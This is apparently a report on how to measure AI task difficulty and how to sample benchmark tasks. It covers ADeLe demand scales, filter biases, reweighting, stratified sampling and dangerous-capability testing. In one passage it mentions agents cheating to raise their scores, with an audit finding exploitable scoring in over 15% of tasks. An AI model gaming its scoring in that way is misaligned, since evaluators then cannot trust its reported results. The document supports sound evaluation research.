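### Rating tasks on several demands

A single difficulty rating doesn't explain why a model fails a task that looks easy. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, and found many such failures. The models generally did worse as tasks became harder for people, but they also failed some of the easiest tasks. Almost none had a range of easy tasks that they could be trusted to get right. The main exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly on medium and hard tasks.

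Those models are now far out of date, and later results differ by type of task. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 got nearly all elementary questions right, but agents still struggled with many of the OSWORLD 2.0 workflows that people find easy.

One explanation is that a task can be easy in most respects but very demanding in one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, developed a method called ADeLe that measures these demands separately by rating each question from 0 to 5 or higher on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. One of the scales, "Volume", is still based on human time. It is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

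GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. The researchers then tested 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, so abilities and demands share the same units.

For example, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model got 90.5% right. The hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands levels of around 4 or 5, and the model got 13.3% right. It did slightly worse on the science questions in GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier half of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but much more specialist knowledge.

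Zhou and colleagues used the demand ratings to train a separate predictor of each model's success on individual questions. The average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Predicting the same chance of success for every question would score 0.5. Differences between strong and weak models don't raise these scores, because each AUC covers one model, but differences between easy and hard benchmarks may. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o, but the paper's figure of 0.88 for GPT-4o is an AUC, which doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

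Failures became steadily more common as demands rose, so some of the apparently erratic failures on easy tasks may come from a demand that people hardly notice. But the researchers tested only text questions, few of which reached level 5, and the strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is now about two years old. The results are therefore weak evidence that the same scales would predict which day-long projects a current agent can finish.

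Another proposal, from May 2026, is to record several practical features of each task, such as the cost of labour, the elapsed time, what a client would pay and how much help a person had to give an AI. The most promising is the combined cost of human and AI work. Baseliners could then use agents as they normally would, which matters because few people want to do long software tasks without them. Cost can also be measured for projects that involve several people, and an expert's hour adds more to it than a beginner's.

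The drawback is that the cost of a task falls as AI improves. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours at $100 an hour and uses $20 of AI, for a total of $320. A year later, with a better agent, the same task might take half an hour of the engineer's time and $30 of AI, for a total of $80. Its measured difficulty would have fallen by three-quarters. Evaluators would need to keep a separate set of costs for each period and check that combined cost predicts success, since price alone predicted little about which freelance projects agents could complete.

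### Whether difficulty estimates stay valid

Difficulties estimated from today's models may be wrong for the next ones if the new models improve more on some tasks than on others. If they improve evenly across tasks, their abilities rise and the ranking of tasks stays the same. But suppose reading a chart and fixing a bug are equally hard for current models, and the next generation gets much better only at reading charts. Predictions that still treat the two tasks as equally hard will be too pessimistic about the chart or too optimistic about the bug.

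In presenting ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues object to item response theory mainly on the grounds that its estimates depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data, so they soon become outdated. The ADeLe Team adds that results can't reveal an ability that all models have, or that none have, because it doesn't distinguish one model from another. The team also points out that studies of different models and benchmarks have found one, two or three underlying abilities. The team is promoting its own alternative, and these objections are arguments rather than measurements of how much difficulties change.

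ADeLe avoids part of the problem because its demand ratings, like human time, don't depend on which models attempted a question. But a new model's chance of success at a given rating can still differ from that of earlier models. If the new model is much better at logical reasoning, a question rated level 4 for logical reasoning will be easier for it than for earlier models, and someone has to run it on enough questions to find this out.

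Difficulty estimates are least reliable for tasks beyond current models. If every model fails two tasks, the results can't show which one the next generation of models will solve first. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis for this reason, but these tasks matter most for forecasting.

There is good evidence that existing agents largely agree on which tasks are hard. Ge and colleagues predicted the results of agents they had left out of the training data, with an AUC of 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified, using only each task's average success rate among other agents. Adding estimates of the left-out agents' strength raised the AUC to 0.930, close to the upper limit of 0.949. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the three figures were 0.839, 0.923 and 0.935.

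This doesn't show that the ranking will hold for a new model, because the language model and the agent program in each left-out agent had each appeared separately in the training data. The method can't predict the ability of a model it has no results for. Ge and colleagues also caution that models and agent programs may stop being interchangeable as companies train them together.

Krsteski and Meyer's data cover a longer period, with agents released between 2023 and 2026. Using a single difficulty per task for all the agents gave an AUC of 0.937, so the order of difficulty can't have changed drastically overall. But the AUC was calculated on the same results used to estimate the difficulties, and a good overall fit could hide large changes on a minority of tasks.

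Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from separate families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Overlapping training data is a possible cause, and it would make models from different companies more likely to find the same tasks hard. However, this evidence comes from one small set of multiple-choice questions.

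ADeLe's ability profiles are evidence that models' abilities change unevenly. Models trained to reason step by step, such as o1, were clearly better at logic, mathematics and understanding other people's intentions. How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. A logic puzzle and an obscure factual question that were equally hard for an older model would therefore often differ in difficulty for a reasoning model. Heavy training on automatically scored tasks could similarly change which tasks a model finds hardest.

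Difficulty estimates are therefore safer for comparing agents of the same generation than for forecasting how later ones will perform. Researchers could test this by estimating task difficulties using only models released before 2025, then checking how well the resulting ranking predicts which tasks models from 2026 fail. Repeating the test separately for software, office work and mathematics would show in which fields the ranking holds and in which evaluators need to estimate it again for each generation.

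## How to draw a task sample when the rankings disagree

A model's success rate on real work depends on how hard each kind of task is for the model and on how common each kind is. Few test suites contain tasks in their real proportions, because developers keep the tasks that are practical to test.

### Five filters and their direction

The table shows how five common requirements for including a task change models' scores, compared with their scores on a random sample of the work the test should represent.

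| Requirement | What it mostly removes | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| A program can score the result | Work that needs someone's judgement | Higher |
| The instructions are self-contained | Work with vague goals or missing background | Higher |
| Timing people on the task is cheap | Long projects and work for rare experts | Higher |
| At least one person has solved it | Broken tasks and tasks too hard for people | Higher, but it can hide what only models can do |
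| Current models fail it | Work that models already do | Lower |

The first two requirements help to explain which fields benchmarks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations and found that most involve programming. The paper estimates that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields supply only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. It concludes that developers prefer work that is easy to specify and check.

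Automatic scoring raises scores when a program accepts work that people would reject. In its study of AI-written code changes, METR (2026) also tried counting a change as a success if maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were still only about half of those from the automatic tests, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap. Agents can also raise their scores by cheating. Bercovich cites an audit of five public benchmarks for command-line agents that found exploitable scoring in more than 15% of tasks. Overly strict tests, like those in OpenAI's audits, lower scores.

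Requiring clear instructions removes both faulty tasks and tasks that are vague because the real work is vague. The 2026 audit *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* examined five benchmarks with public results and found that dropping flawed or ambiguous tasks raised the average score on all five. Dropping a task corrects the score if nobody could have known what the task required. But if a competent employee would have found out by asking a colleague, the vagueness is part of the job, and developers could keep the task and give the agent someone to ask.

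Tasks left out because they take too much time or money are mostly long ones. Bercovich wrote a task in which an agent had to install Windows XP on a simulated computer without anyone clicking through the setup, but Terminal Bench left it out of its first version because it took too long to run. Timing people is even harder. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable timings for 29% of its 228 tasks. A shortage of long tasks raises the average score, but it can raise or lower a time horizon, because the upper end of the success curve then has to be extrapolated.

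Tasks excluded because no person has solved them are usually hard for models too, but the exceptions matter most for safety. Bercovich points out that a model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days. If the developers drop such a task because every baseliner gives up, they also lose the evidence that models can do it.

### Choosing tasks because models fail them

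Dropping tasks that models already solve can hide progress. Suppose the best model solves 400 tasks in a pool of 1,000, and developers build a test from the other 600. The next year's model solves 700 of the original 1,000, including the first 400, so it scores 300 out of 600, or 50%. The developers then drop those 300 as well. The following model solves 850 of the pool, including those 700, so it scores 150 out of 300. The published score is still 50%, although success on the whole pool rose from 70% to 85%.

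Choosing tasks because a model failed them can also create a false appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and developers run it once and keep the 100 it fails. Its score on the new test is 0%, but it would get about 50% if they ran it again. An equally good model released a month later would also get about 50% and appear to be a large improvement.

Many developers filter tasks with a panel of models instead of a single one. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows that a model's own vote on such a panel can lower its score but never raise it. The vote matters only when the other votes leave a task exactly at the cutoff. The task then stays in the test if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it. Li simulated panels for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, keeping the tasks that fewer than half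 of the panel solved. A model's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 percentage points on a panel of eight and by 0.39 points on a panel of 96. The penalty comes from scoring models on the same answers that determined their votes, so fresh runs reduce it. On BigCodeBench, about a third of it remained when Li scored the models on differently worded prompts.

A filter also reflects the abilities of the model that developers used. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5, seeing only the answer options, got just 20.4% right. GPT-5.6 got 51.5% of the same questions right under the same condition.

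Evaluators can spend less on solved tasks by keeping them in the suite but running only some of them. If 300 tasks have become easy for all recent models, evaluators can run a random 30 and count each one ten times. Scores then remain comparable with earlier years, and evaluators will notice if a new model fails tasks that its predecessors could do.

### Correcting a sample with too many clear tasks

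Suppose 30% of the four-hour work in some occupation is clearly specified and 70% is vague. A model succeeds on 80% of the clear tasks and 30% of the vague ones, so its true success rate is

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

Clear tasks are easier to turn into tests, so the developers build a suite in which 90% of the tasks are clear. The model scores

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

The suite overstates the model's success by 30 points. Every task does take people four hours and the scoring is perfect, so measuring human time more accurately wouldn't reduce the error.

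Reweighting helps because it combines the separate success rates for clear and vague tasks in the tasks' real proportions, which gives 45% again. In effect, each clear task counts as a third of a task (0.3 / 0.9) and each vague one as seven (0.7 / 0.1). *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this method for a test with prompts rewritten in different styles. Rewriting failed more often for hard questions, which left too many easy ones, so the researchers sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty and restored the original mix.

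For this to work, the evaluators must know the real proportions. If they believed that only half of the work was vague, they would report 55%. The vague tasks in the suite must also resemble vague tasks in general. If the developers picked the ten least vague ones they could find, the evaluators can't learn how the model does on the others by changing the weights.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise. In a suite of 100 tasks, only ten are vague, yet they get most of the weight. The 95% margin of error is about ±20 points, roughly what 19 tasks drawn in the real proportions would give.

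If the suite has no vague tasks, there are none to reweight. The model's success rate on vague tasks, which make up 70% of the work, could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Li explains that when a rule is certain to exclude something, no weighting of the remaining tasks can make up for it. Even a small sample of vague tasks would be more useful than hundreds more clear ones.

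The same problem affects comparisons between models. If model A beats model B by ten points on clear tasks, but B leads by more than 4.3 points on the vague 70% of tasks, B is better overall. An evaluator who has tested only clear tasks can report this break-even point so that readers can judge whether such a lead is plausible.

### Drawing the sample

A better sample starts with a precise claim, such as "this agent can complete half of our accounting department's four-hour tasks without help, to a standard the department head would accept". The claim determines which tasks are relevant, who judges the results and whether the agent may ask questions.

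The next step is to define the sampling frame, the list of tasks to draw from. A company might use its log of finished tickets. Evaluators making claims about the whole economy could use Wang and colleagues' list of 5,806 computer-based tasks in 743 occupations, which includes employment and pay figures for each occupation. Evaluators should report how many tasks they remove from the frame and why, so that readers know what the score leaves out. A frame based on what people already ask AI to do is biased by which tasks users choose to give it. *SQBench* (2026), a set of 220 workflow tasks from four industries, isn't a representative sample of any larger set of tasks, and its developers limit their claims to those 220.

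Evaluators then divide the frame into groups, called strata, and draw tasks at random from each. Human time should define some of the strata, but the example of clear and vague tasks shows that at least one other feature is necessary, such as the field of work, how vague the request is or whether the task requires looking at a screen. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) discusses the choice between one pooled estimate and separate estimates for each stratum. Separate estimates let readers check each group and reweight the results for a different mix of tasks.

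Even a rough prediction of how hard each task is for models is a useful second feature for grouping tasks. Evaluators can then take extra tasks from the groups where the human and model rankings disagree. In an invented example, the sampling frame has 1,000 tasks and the evaluators can run only 100.

| Group | Tasks in frame | Tasks run | Successes | Each task run counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
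| Short for people, predicted easy for models | 500 | 25 | 23 | 20 |
| Short for people, predicted hard for models | 100 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Long for people, predicted easy for models | 100 | 25 | 16 | 4 |
| Long for people, predicted hard for models | 300 | 25 | 3 | 12 |

The model succeeded on 50 of the 100 tasks, but these tasks are not representative of the frame. Multiplying each result by the number in the last column gives an estimate of 592 successes in 1,000 tasks, or 59%. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a standard survey method that *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) applies to small subsets of benchmarks.

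Leaving out the weights would distort the success curve even more than the average. The model would appear to succeed on 62% of short tasks and 38% of long ones, when the weighted figures are 82% and 25%. An evaluator who oversamples disagreements and forgets the weights will greatly underestimate how well human time predicts the model's success.

In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 10 for a simple random sample of 100 tasks. The gain comes from dividing the tasks into groups, and drawing from each group in proportion to its size would make the margin slightly smaller still. Oversampling is worthwhile because it provides 25 tasks instead of about ten from each group where the rankings disagree. Disagreement can be a good sign of where errors are. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) tested whether recorded mouse clicks still worked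 after a switch to a new model. In a pilot, the errors were largest where the recorded click and the new model's own choice differed.

Evaluators should decide on the task groups before they run the models they want to test. Otherwise, they may again choose tasks based on which ones those models fail.

### Measuring and reporting

Several people should attempt each task, because single timings are noisy. Averaging four successful timings would narrow METR's error range from a factor of about three to about 1.7. But adding baseliners can't remove an error they all share. If they are all new to the project, the average will still be a newcomer's time. Evaluators should therefore report the baseliners' experience and familiarity with the material, how they were paid, and how many gave up.

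A trial run before release can catch faulty tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), seven of the recorded failures (4.7%) came from broken tasks, including some that sent agents to search engines that no longer worked. The paper recommends replaying a stratified subsample first and having people in the profession help define the tasks.

Publishing each task's results, human time and stratum lets others apply their own weights. Developers can still keep the task descriptions private so that models don't train on them. Li adds that developers who use a panel of models to filter tasks should name those models and report their scores separately.

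Even with full results, an average depends on what counts as one unit. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on a suite's 20 near-identical puzzles and 40% of the time on its 20 unrelated tasks. The average is 65% if every task counts equally, 42% if the puzzles count as a single family with the same weight as each of the other tasks, and 49% with METR's square-root weights. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the 65% describes a random task from the suite and the 42% a random family, while METR's weighting is a compromise between the two.

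A report that gives a headline time horizon should also give the slope and some indication of how much tasks of the same length differ. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's chance of success at several task lengths, measured by how long people take, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines for two lengths nearly meet, as they do for 4 and 15 minutes, models succeed about equally often at both, so a longer horizon means little. Differences between tasks also affect rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the tickets within each project and found 12 models in the top tier of SWE-bench Verified.

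### Where published advice conflicts

In the April 2026 guideline, Bercovich argues from experience as a Terminal Bench contributor and reviewer that good tasks are "adversarial, difficult, and legible". The instructions should state a goal without giving hints, and the scoring should resist cheating. The difficulty should come from the problem itself, not from formatting errors such as putting a dollar sign in a field for plain numbers. The task should also be short enough for an outsider to understand.

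Terminal Bench 3's rules define difficulty by what is hard for a human expert. Bercovich accepts this as a starting point, but recommends running several strong models and reading their failures. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck because it opened nano, a simple text editor, and couldn't operate it. Reading a failed run shows whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair.

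*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on the mix of tasks. It examines tau2-bench, in which agents handle customer requests. Telecom tasks took 59.6 steps on average, compared with about 25 for airline tasks and 27 for shop tasks. Three models scored 74% to 79% on the shop tasks but 34% to 49% on the telecom tasks, so a plain average depends heavily on the mix. For example, a model with 75% on shop tasks and 40% on telecom tasks would average 68% if a fifth of the tasks were telecom and 47% if four-fifths were.

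One solution is to build artificial tasks. An agent fills gaps in a timetable or a meal plan, and the developers control length by the number of gaps and difficulty by the number of tempting wrong options. Agents took more steps when there were more gaps and scored lower when there were more wrong options.

Bercovich would probably object to such tasks, because under the guideline tasks should be real engineering problems, and making a task bigger doesn't make it better. Artificial tasks are still useful for testing whether length itself causes failure, as Zhao did with chains of arithmetic. But evaluators learn little about how much office work an agent can do by having it fill in timetables, or by giving it real problems if reviewers accept only the hard ones. To measure that, they need to weight real tasks by how common they are, which also solves the problem of the plain average.

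Wang and colleagues oppose any use of human time, because it reflects differences between people as well as the difficulty of the task. They count the steps in a workflow instead. However, they derive these steps from recordings of agents at work, so the count may partly reflect how agents approach a task. When they used a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of cases.

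### What better sampling costs

The number of strata grows quickly. Five ranges of human time, four fields and two levels of vagueness make 40 strata, so ten tasks in each would mean 400 tasks. METR's original collection had 170. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the uncertainty acceptable. The team had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining.

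Long tasks take up most of such a budget. At $75 an hour, having four people attempt a 16-hour task costs $4,800, and 30 such tasks cost $144,000. If half the attempts fail, as they did in METR's original study, four successful timings per task would cost about twice as much. Evaluators could save money by timing people on a random sample of the tasks in each stratum, using experts' estimates for the rest, and checking the estimates against the timed tasks.

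Running agents is also expensive and slow. Yang and colleagues found that waiting for the test environment, such as a simulated website or customer, took up 34% to 41% of evaluation time on two benchmarks. A small sample can reduce both the expense and the time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) estimated agents' full scores on OSWorld from 32 tasks, drawn at random within levels of difficulty, with an average error of 5.08 points. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of 40% from one of 60%, but not to rank two leading models three points apart.

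### Matching the sample to the claim

To support a claim about a trend, an evaluation should use the same tasks and scoring for every model. The tasks should range widely enough in difficulty that the oldest models solve some and the newest fail some. The mix of tasks affects a trend less than it affects a success rate, provided that models improve at similar speeds on each kind of task. Measuring the trend separately for clear and vague tasks would test whether they do.

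The level of the scores hardly matters for claims about which model is better. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), tasks built from existing benchmarks were 10.7 points harder than tasks built from real-world records, but the two sets ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends ranking models with fewer tasks by choosing those of medium difficulty, since tasks that every agent passes or fails can't separate them. Random subsets sometimes ranked the models very badly, and the worst had a rank correlation of −0.19. But a test made only of medium-difficulty tasks can't be used to estimate how much work a model can do.

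A claim about automation should be based on a random sample of real work, including the vague and tedious parts, with each kind of work weighted by the hours or wages that go into it. The people who would use the output should judge it. Trends and rankings can still be right if all the scores share a bias, but a 30-point bias makes an automation estimate wrong by 30 points.

To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs a different kind of sample, because an average can hide the few tasks that matter. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) treats estimating an agent's success rate and finding its failures early as separate goals. A safety evaluator needs to find successes instead, and should oversample tasks that take people a long time but are likely to be easy for models. Filters that raise scores are fairly harmless here, since they lead to false alarms. Requiring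 that a person has solved each task is riskier, because it can remove the tasks the evaluator should oversample.

A model that fails every sampled task may also still succeed on others like them. If it fails all of 60 randomly drawn tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 5%. This follows from the rule of thumb that, when there are no successes, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of tasks. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 tasks, all of them failed. The limit applies only to the kinds of tasks in the frame, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could cause harm.
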